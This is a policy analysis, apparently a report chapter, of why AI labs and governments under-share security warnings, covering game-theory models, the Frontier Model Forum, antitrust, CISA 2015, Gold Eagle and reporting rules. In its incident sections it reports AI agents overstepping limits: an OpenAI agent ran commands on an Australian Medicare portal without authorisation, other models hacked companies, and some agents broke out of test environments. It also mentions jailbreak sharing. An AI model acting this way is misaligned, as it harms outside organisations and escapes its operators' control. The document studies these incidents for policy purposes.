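*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to two firms that share what they learn from their security spending. Part of each firm's spending then protects the other firm too, so each spends less. Whether security improves depends on how well the shared information replaces a firm's own efforts. The table gives three cases, with spending in arbitrary units. The first two use invented numbers in the paper's formulas, and the third is the paper's example.

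| Effect of shared information | Each firm's spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the firm's own spending one for one | Falls from 10 to 8 | Unchanged |
| Cuts the risk that the firm's own spending leaves | Falls from 9 to 4 | Falls from 10% to 5% |
| Cuts the remaining risk, but the firm relaxes too much | Falls from 1.70 to 1.56 | Rises from 0.185% to 0.194% |

In the top row, each firm shares a quarter of what it learns. It spends 8 and gets the equivalent of 2 from its partner, which adds up to the 10 it would have spent alone. The firms are better off in all three cases because the money they save outweighs any extra risk. The public might not be better off in the last case, because it bears much of the harm from a theft.

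These results assume that somebody makes the firms share. Gordon and colleagues prove that if each firm decides for itself, the only equilibrium is for neither to share anything. A firm gains nothing directly from what it tells its partner, and it loses a little because a better-informed partner spends less on security and then has less to share in return. Each firm would therefore rather keep its own discoveries private and free-ride on the other's.

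The model also leaves out that a firm may profit from a rival's breach by winning over its customers, which probably gives AI labs another reason to stay silent. Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for its partner's losses, offset by a fixed payment, so that each has a reason to protect both. But the charge depends on measuring those losses, which nobody can do when a theft goes undetected.

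Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding customers to the model. When firms cooperate on security, customers trust both more and buy more from both. Without that gain in trust, neither firm shares anything. With it, if one firm shares more or invests more in security, the other has a reason to do the same, so sharing increases security spending instead of replacing it. The effect is stronger when the firms sell similar products, partly because sharing softens price competition.

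AI labs only partly fit this description. They do share a reputation, because an accident at one lab can make customers and regulators nervous about all of them. But customers can't see a confidential warning, so it will raise their trust only if it leads to noticeably fewer accidents. A lab may also care more about having the best model than about keeping prices up.

### Trading warnings over time

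Suppose two labs each have a warning that would be worth 3 to the other, and a lab loses 1 by sending its warning. The table shows what a lab gains.

| | Rival shares | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Lab shares | 2 | −1 |
| Lab stays silent | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single exchange neither lab shares, although both would gain 2 if both did.

Repeated exchanges can change this. Suppose the labs get new warnings every round, and each stops sharing for good if the other withholds one. A lab that withholds gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round. Let δ be how much a lab values the next round compared with the present one. Sharing forever is worth 2/(1 − δ), while withholding is worth 3 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3. More generally, δ must be at least the sender's loss from sharing a warning divided by the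 receiver's gain.

Two labs that expected to deal with each other for years would easily meet the one-third threshold. But leads in AI change quickly, and the leading lab tends to meet new problems first, so it may have many warnings to give while receiving few. If its rival has something useful to share in only half the rounds, the leader shares only if δ is at least two thirds. If the rival has something useful in a third of the rounds or fewer, the leader has nothing to gain from sharing, however patient it is.

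Labs may also have too few chances to exchange warnings. Suppose serious warnings come up once a year and a lab thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival will still be a useful partner next year. Its δ is then at most 0.3, so it stays silent. Slow exchanges also make each warning less valuable. *AI Security Priorities* points out that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months.

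Honesty is also hard to check. A lab can't tell whether a silent rival has nothing to report or is hiding something. If only a quarter of withheld warnings are ever discovered, δ must again be at least two thirds. A rival could also exaggerate a danger to make the lab waste time on it.

A larger group can make sharing more attractive. In a group of six, a lab that sends one warning might receive five, worth 15 in total. If the lab still loses only 1 by sharing, δ needs to be only one fifteenth, provided that the others notice when a lab stops sharing and cut it off. But if the lab loses 1 for every rival it helps, it loses 5 in total, and δ must again be at least one third.

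### What labs share at present

Such a group exists. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards) and data poisoning
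- threats, such as who is trying to break in and how
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

In some early exchanges the sender gave up little, because the Forum briefed members on jailbreaks and threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. By February 2026 members had also exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. According to the Forum's May 2026 issue brief, recipients may use what they learn only to make AI safer and more secure, which reduces the risk to trade secrets.

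The Forum reports concrete improvements at its member firms but gives no figures. The full agreement is not public, and the online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that outsiders therefore can't tell how the members would enforce it, if at all. Enforcement matters because firms in Gordon and colleagues' model share nothing unless someone makes them. The agreement also excludes xAI and the Chinese labs, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies.

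OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to share information that helps them detect distillation by Chinese competitors, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A lab can describe a suspicious network of accounts without revealing how it trains its models. The amount each lab shares is not public.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models, and both published the results. Both labs risked being embarrassed by what the other found. Felstead (2025) points out in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the tests covered only models already on the market. Neither lab had to show its rival an unreleased model, and any dangerous flaw would already have reached customers.

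### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law, which protects competition, limits what rivals can agree on. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output as illegal, whatever the reason. They judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

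Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cites a case in which engineers argued that competing on price was unsafe. The Supreme Court called that argument "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the basic policy of antitrust law.

Labs can exchange technical warnings about cyberattacks with little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that they meant signs of an attack and ways to stop it, not prices, customers or business plans. A 2015 law exempts such exchanges from antitrust law, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The House has voted to extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry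 Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

The law is less clear about problems specific to AI. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that existing safe harbours, which protect those who share information from liability, may not cover information about data poisoning. A warning about what an unreleased model can do might also reveal a lab's product plans. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked the public what new guidance should cover.

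Labs' fear of antitrust law seems largely unfounded when it comes to sharing warnings, but much better founded when it comes to agreeing to slow down. Felstead thinks that sharing incident reports is unlikely to raise serious concerns, but that an agreement to pause development could count as an illegal restriction of output. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, also said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company's current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

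The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was more suspicious. He said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that big companies would use it to keep out competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* describes one way this could happen. A lab that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

Even an unfounded fear of antitrust cases can keep labs quiet. Private companies can also bring these cases, and government guidance would not stop them. In the example above, if legal worries mean that a lab loses 2 instead of 1 by giving a warning, δ must be at least two thirds instead of one third.

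The government could reduce this fear without changing the law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts surveyed opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Some suggested business review letters, which labs can already request from the Justice Department to learn how it would respond to a particular plan.

Congress has also considered a narrow antitrust exemption, proposed by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, that would let labs share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured an exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. By early November the Senate had not begun debating its version of the bill.

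### Why labs share more about attackers than about their own mistakes

Antitrust law can't be the main reason labs share so little, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperated against distillation before any new guidance or exemption. They had a strong common interest in doing so because a cheap copy of one lab's model competes with all three. If a lab gains 1.5 when a rival stops copiers and loses 1 by warning that rival, it should send the warning even if the rival gives nothing in return.

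Being a target of distillation is not very embarrassing either, and may suggest that a model is worth copying. Toner (2026) told the Senate that all three labs had published information about distillation attacks on their services.

A lab gains much less from admitting a mistake of its own. The rival learns how to avoid the same mistake and may win over worried customers, while the lab faces questions from regulators and perhaps lawsuits. Suppose the lab loses 4 by admitting the mistake and the rival still gains 3. Then δ would have to be at least 4/3 for the lab to speak up, so even a lab that cared as much about the future as the present (δ = 1) would stay silent.

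Labs do sometimes admit serious mistakes, especially when outsiders have been harmed. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI took responsibility for the accident and added that it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test that led to it. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet.

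OpenAI may have needed the five days to investigate, so the gap is not evidence of a cover-up. But in both cases, victims could have spoken up. A near-miss has no victims to report it, even though a private warning about one could prompt other labs to check their own test environments before an accident.

The Forum's brief recommends voluntary sharing of near-misses. It also warns that companies will hold back information if telling each other about a problem creates a duty to report it to regulators. But the Forum's agreement mainly covers flaws in models, outside threats and dangerous capabilities, and it doesn't clearly cover a lab's own operational mistakes, such as a badly isolated test environment.

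Removing the lab's name from a report would make it less embarrassing to share. But *AI Security Priorities* notes that existing channels are not designed to consistently remove sensitive details from reports of AI incidents and pass them on to competing labs. Even a channel that did this well would offer limited anonymity, because if it had only six members, they could often guess whose mistake it was.

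## Why labs and governments share less than they could

A lab can admit a mistake to its government without helping a competitor. Labs still hold back because the government can regulate them, sue them or restrict their products, and because whatever officials learn may reach Congress or the press. Officials also withhold information, mainly to protect the spies and methods they used to get it.

### What each side holds that the other needs

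A lab has records of attempted break-ins to its own systems, knows what its unreleased models can do, and may be the only one to know that an AI agent has misbehaved. In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web points out that no regulator had caught any of these incidents.

Governments know more about attackers than AI labs do, because their intelligence services watch the same hackers attack many targets. Governments can also warn the next victim, which may be a water company that no lab would think to call.

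Suppose an engineer's account logs in to a lab's network at three in the morning from a rented server abroad. The lab might conclude that the engineer is on holiday. An intelligence agency might know that a foreign spy service rents that server, but not that anyone has used it to log in to a lab. Only someone with both facts can tell that a foreign state is inside the lab's network.

Such cooperation has worked in other industries. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, broke into American telephone networks. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), companies, the FBI and other agencies worked together, contained the breach and produced information for 80 other countries.

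### What a lab risks by telling the government

A lab's report to the government can become evidence in court, as can a warning to a rival lab. The report may also become public through a leak or a freedom-of-information request. And officials who learn of a danger may respond with new rules for that lab or for all labs.

On 10 August, soon after the summer disclosures, 29 members of Congress wrote to Sam Altman demanding OpenAI's logs of the Hugging Face break-in, and 22 wrote to Dario Amodei about Anthropic's three incidents. They also wanted both men to testify under oath, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*. The requests were reasonable, but a lab with an undisclosed incident could see that the companies getting letters were the ones that had disclosed theirs.

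Congress has no regular way to learn about attempts to steal model weights, so its members have to ask the labs. In April 2026 Senator Banks's office (2026) announced letters asking nine AI companies whether they had policies for notifying the government of security threats. In September Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to labs to ask what attempts on their weights they knew of. Other parts of the government may have known more, because a lab may have told the FBI or the NSA in confidence.

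### What stops a government from warning a lab

A classified warning can go only to people with a security clearance, who normally have to read it in an approved room. US clearances are generally open only to citizens, while labs recruit from all over the world. Suppose a lab has 100 security engineers, four of them with clearances, and an agency tells those four that a foreign intelligence service is breaking in through one brand of network equipment. The four can't tell the other 96 why that equipment should be replaced over the weekend.

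An agency can write an unclassified version of a classified warning that describes the signs of an attack but leaves out how anyone learned of it. This often works for simple advice, such as blocking an address. It works less well when the advice is expensive to follow, since a lab asked to shut down a training cluster for a week will want to see the evidence.

Acting on a warning can also expose its source. If a lab blocks ten servers that a foreign spy service was secretly using, the service will suspect that someone has penetrated its operation and switch to new ones. The intelligence agency that gave the warning then loses its view of every other target those servers were attacking. The lab gets most of the benefit while the agency bears most of the loss, which is the same kind of externality that leads labs to spend too little on security.

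Classification restricts even people who favour more sharing. A joint report on Chinese AI models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) devoted a chapter of its recommendations to sharing threat information, but put some of its own material in a classified annex.

Governments may withhold security findings for political reasons as well as to protect secrets. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in a NIST exercise and found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems. NIST never published the results. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. Company representatives attended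 the exercise, so the developers that took part probably learned something, but other developers did not get the report.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main contact point for labs, was also weak for much of 2026. In August, Khanna complained to the Commerce Secretary that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

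### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress tried to reduce the risks for companies with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, often called CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency CISA. The Act is a safe harbour for two kinds of information. "Cyber threat indicators" are signs of an attack or of a weakness that an attacker could use, and "defensive measures" are ways to stop one. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) sets out the main protections for a company that follows the Act's rules:

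- Nobody can successfully sue it for monitoring its own systems for threats or for sharing such information.
- It can exchange the information with competitors without breaking antitrust law.
- The public can't obtain the information through freedom-of-information laws.
- It keeps its trade secrets and its lawyer-client privilege in whatever it shares.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

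These protections cover the act of sharing, not the events reported. If a lab tells CISA how its AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital can still sue over the break-in, though not over the report. The Act therefore helps a company much more when it is the victim than when its own model caused the incident.

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has since renewed it only for short periods.

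| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, with retroactive cover for both gaps |
| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

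At the start of December 2026, the Act was less than two weeks from expiring. Most members of both parties support it, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035 and require the government to remain able to send companies threat indicators in real time, as far as secrecy rules allow, MeriTalk reports.

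The lapses may have done less harm than industry groups feared. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reported that the gap in 2025 seemed to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies that already exchange warnings daily have contracts and habits to rely on, and many probably expected Congress to renew the Act. But lawyers for a lab setting up a new arrangement have to advise on a programme meant to last for years under a law that may expire in weeks.

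### Gold Eagle

The newest channel between AI companies and the US government is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House launched it on 14 July 2026 under an executive order from June. AI now finds so many flaws that several people may report the same one. Gold Eagle is supposed to sort the reports and get the urgent ones to the right people.

The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) manage the clearinghouse, according to Mondaq. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, can join voluntarily. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) named Anthropic as an expected member, but the government didn't publish a member list at the launch.

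Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in software that many banks use. The report would then go through these steps, based on the description in ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*:

1. The lab submits the flaw, and Gold Eagle checks that it is real.
2. Gold Eagle looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and merges them.
3. If the report meets CISA's rules for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, an online platform run by Carnegie Mellon University.
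4. The software's maker, the lab and other researchers discuss the flaw there and work out a repair.
5. The maker releases the repair, and the flaw becomes public.

People can also report a flaw directly through VINCE. According to Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, they can do so anonymously but must give contact details if they want to join the discussion with the software's maker.

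Lawyers advise companies to find out whether the 2015 Act protects a report before they send it. If the Act has expired or doesn't clearly apply, Mondaq suggests looking for protection in the company's participation contract or in government policies. A contract can require the parties to keep a secret, but it can't stop a third party from suing. Companies should also decide in advance who may report a flaw and when to involve a lawyer, to avoid accidentally giving up legal privilege. Industry groups told Congress that the programme would be "fundamentally at risk" without the Act, and National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned that its core protections might be temporary.

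Confidentiality was another weak point at the launch. Mondaq's *The White House's "Gold Eagle" Cybersecurity Initiative* notes that the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive reports. A collection of unpatched flaws would be extremely useful to a foreign spy service, so a lab has good reason to ask how its reports will be protected before contributing.

Several experts doubt that Gold Eagle will change much. Katie Moussouris of the security firm Luta Security said that the bottleneck has always been having the people to fix bugs, not finding more of them, and Gold Eagle can't make anyone fix them. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first.

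Gold Eagle's scope is the bigger limitation for closing the adoption gap. The programme mostly takes reports of flaws in other people's software, which a lab can make without embarrassment. Reports of an active break-in or a mistake by the lab's own agent have to go through separate channels.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending in Australia. The agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and left a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

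Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
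| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach and another four to report it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent those four weeks "validating and investigating the facts". That explains why a full account took time, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August so that the portal's owner could start looking for the flaw during the investigation. Because it didn't, anyone else who discovered the flaw had four more weeks to use it.

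The choice of recipient added to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day and which also attracted hoaxes. Australia's deputy prime minister had met Altman in person about a week before the email. The company clearly had a way to reach senior ministers, but its security team used the public inbox.

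Australia's government didn't detect the intrusion, and it took nine days to pass the news from one agency to the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). By then his staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the incident before they were ready to.

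Either fear of liability or poor preparation could explain OpenAI's delay, and the published timeline fits both explanations equally well. Ministers raised the possibility of a crime once they knew, and Altman acknowledged that the company's protocols had not been good enough. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models. Cases that affect outsiders go on a "Slow Track", although OpenAI intends to publish a first notice as soon as possible.

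### Why the cryptography disclosure worked

Three months later, OpenAI and Anthropic handled a more dangerous secret much better. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement published by OpenAI on 5 December 2026, they said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or reveal their methods.

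Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA had publicly urged the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight large technology companies called on everyone else to do the same. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic and had received a private briefing, moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'*.

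The labs could report the weaknesses without exposing any negligence or inviting a lawsuit, because the flaws had always been present in mathematics that other people had designed. Reporting them also showed how capable the labs' models were. The government relies on cryptography to protect its own secrets, so it had good reason to welcome an early warning.

The labs could tell everything to only a few people and still give the public useful advice, partly because the remedy already existed. The people who fix an ordinary software flaw need to know where it is, and any of them might leak it. Here, defenders didn't need to know what was wrong with the old standards to switch to ones NIST had already published.

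The recipient, the NSA, was also better prepared than Services Australia because it employs mathematicians who can judge such a claim and routinely handles secrets. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency also called the discovery new and valid but gave no details.

Even so, the NSA and the labs disagreed about what to do next. The NSA had reportedly asked the labs to pause AI cryptography research, or at least to leave it to small teams that coordinated closely with the agency (HeadTopics, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*). The labs replied in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They appeared to be continuing their tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate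 threat* (2026). If the government regularly asked labs to stop the research behind the discoveries they reported, labs would have a reason to report later.

Withholding the details made the warning harder to interpret. On 2 December the NSA described a "significant threat", but in a joint statement with CISA and the White House's cyber office it said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two, according to The National's *US tech companies call for adoption of advanced encryption* (2026). Both can be true, since a weakness can be serious in the long run without helping criminals today. But a company without a briefing had to guess how fast to move. Britain kept its existing targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest, years later than Cloudflare's. The labs also didn't disclose when they made their discoveries, so outsiders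 can't check how promptly they reported them.

### How political conflict damages trust

In March 2026 the US government called Anthropic an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The two were disputing the company's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

Such a conflict makes sharing information riskier. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to report a weakness in its security. In this invented example, it would gain 3 from the government's help, lose 1 in staff time, and lose 10 more if officials later used the report against it. If the lab thinks the chance of that is 10%, it expects to gain 1 by reporting (3 − 1 − 1). If a public quarrel raises the chance to 30%, it expects to lose 1 (3 − 1 − 3), so it doesn't report the weakness. Officials face a similar choice, because few of them would want to explain why they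 gave classified intelligence to a company that their government had called a risk.

In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours and restored them gradually after negotiations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. In August a group of senators complained of a "black-box" process in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026). They warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if they thought American ones could disappear without explanation. Labs that can't predict what officials will do with test results also have a reason to share fewer of them.

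Yet Anthropic kept cooperating. By July it had promised federal officials early access to some of its threat intelligence, and it later reported the cryptographic weaknesses. Political conflict evidently doesn't stop a lab from sharing when the lab has little to lose. Conflict is more likely to prevent reports the lab was already hesitant to make, such as an admission of weak security, and outsiders would never know those reports were missing.

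### Mandatory reports and voluntary ones

Labs' reports to the US federal government about their own AI incidents are largely voluntary, including those requested in the October 2026 practices. California's frontier AI law of 2025, however, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a lab might not have to report under that law that a spy service stole its best model. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and its accompanying code of practice allows five days to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights.

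After the Medicare breach, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including compulsory reporting within a fixed time and a new regulator that could impose large penalties. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from those penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government had not yet set the reporting deadline.

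Protecting labs that report promptly can encourage reporting as much as a large fine can. Suppose a lab loses 4 units by reporting an incident. If it stays silent, there is a 10% chance that the incident comes out anyway, and then the lab loses the 4 units plus a fine. The fine must exceed 36 to make reporting the better choice. If protection halves the loss from reporting to 2, a fine just over 16 is enough. A higher chance of discovery also reduces the fine needed. At 50%, without protection, a fine just over 4 would be enough. Services Australia did not know that an agent had been in its portal, which suggests that the chance of discovery is low for some incidents.

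Reporting deadlines also do little about incidents that labs haven't found. A rule that gave OpenAI 72 hours after it recorded the Medicare breach would have brought the email forward by about 26 days, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. OpenAI found the breach because it chose to search its old records. If the deadline runs from when a lab discovers an incident, a lab can avoid the duty to report by not searching. A useful law would therefore also require labs to keep logs of what their agents do and to review them regularly.

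Compulsory reporting suits events that have harmed outsiders or let someone else obtain a model's weights, because these are fairly easy to define and the victims need to know quickly. It suits near-misses less well, because they are numerous and hard to define, and a lab that fears punishment can decide that an event was too minor to count. A confidential voluntary channel would probably bring in more near-miss reports, provided that regulators could not use them to punish the sender.

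Governments could cheaply improve either system by giving labs a contact who answers at any hour and can pass a warning to the right agency. Under a 72-hour rule, OpenAI could have met the deadline and its email could still have gone unopened until the following afternoon.

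## Why governments are slow to require better security

If a government required the same level of security from every frontier lab, no lab it covered would have to fear being overtaken by a less careful one. But in early December 2026, the United States still had no general rule about how well a lab must guard its model weights.

To turn a recommendation into an enforced rule, a government has to agree that there is a problem, give an agency authority over it, write a standard, inspect the labs and punish those that fall short. If each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success and the steps were independent, all five would succeed only about a third of the time. In practice the steps are linked, because a president who dislikes regulation can hold up all of them.

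### Agreeing that there is a problem

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also dismissed the claim that AI will destroy the world as a hoax, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). His view mattered in Congress. Republicans there had at first waited for the White House to set the direction, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a lobbying team's summary. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described consensus as elusive.

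More visible dangers also draw legislators' attention away from theft. After AI agents broke out of test environments that summer, members of Congress proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require labs to maintain ways to shut down their systems, and a Stop Rogue AI Act on tracking and controlling agents. Both proposals followed incidents with known victims, but legislators have had no comparable public case of model weight theft to respond to.

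The history of the electricity grid shows how long agreement can take even after a disaster. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of security rules in other American industries, describes a power failure in 1965 that cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry set up a voluntary scheme, which some companies did not fully follow. Congress made the rules enforceable in 2005, after an even larger blackout in 2003.

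Governments sometimes act before a disaster. The United States regulated security at high-risk chemical plants partly because more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of one. But nobody can make a similar count of the people a stolen AI model would endanger.

### The June executive order

Lobbying seems to have shaped Executive Order 14409, Trump's main action on frontier AI in 2026. He was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive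 Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR, and the final version allowed 30.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary review:

1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a threshold based on classified tests of hacking ability.
2. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
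3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the order does not require labs to guard their weights. It also explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The order also divides the work among many officials. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design the review, in consultation with the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary. None of the agencies with relevant expertise can order a lab to fix a weak defence. The NSA knows a great deal about foreign spies but has no general power to regulate private companies. CISA can issue binding security directives only to civilian federal agencies, and NIST writes standards that companies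 are usually free to ignore.

The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and showed it to selected companies the next day but did not publish it. People briefed on the contents told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the reviews, with no single office in charge.

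During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who used it. These conditions resemble parts of RAND's SL4, but they are voluntary and last for at most a month. A spy who can't reach the weights during the review can steal them during the months of training and testing before it, or after it ends.

### The Commerce Department's export order

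Ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department took a much stronger step under existing export law. In a letter of 12 June, it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included giving access to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export controls normally restrict transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called these controls unprecedented because they covered merely using a model.

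The government did not publish the letter at the time, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Other labs therefore had little guidance on how to avoid a similar order. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, Anthropic said it believed there had been a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop frontier labs from releasing new models. Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticised the order, according to Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026).

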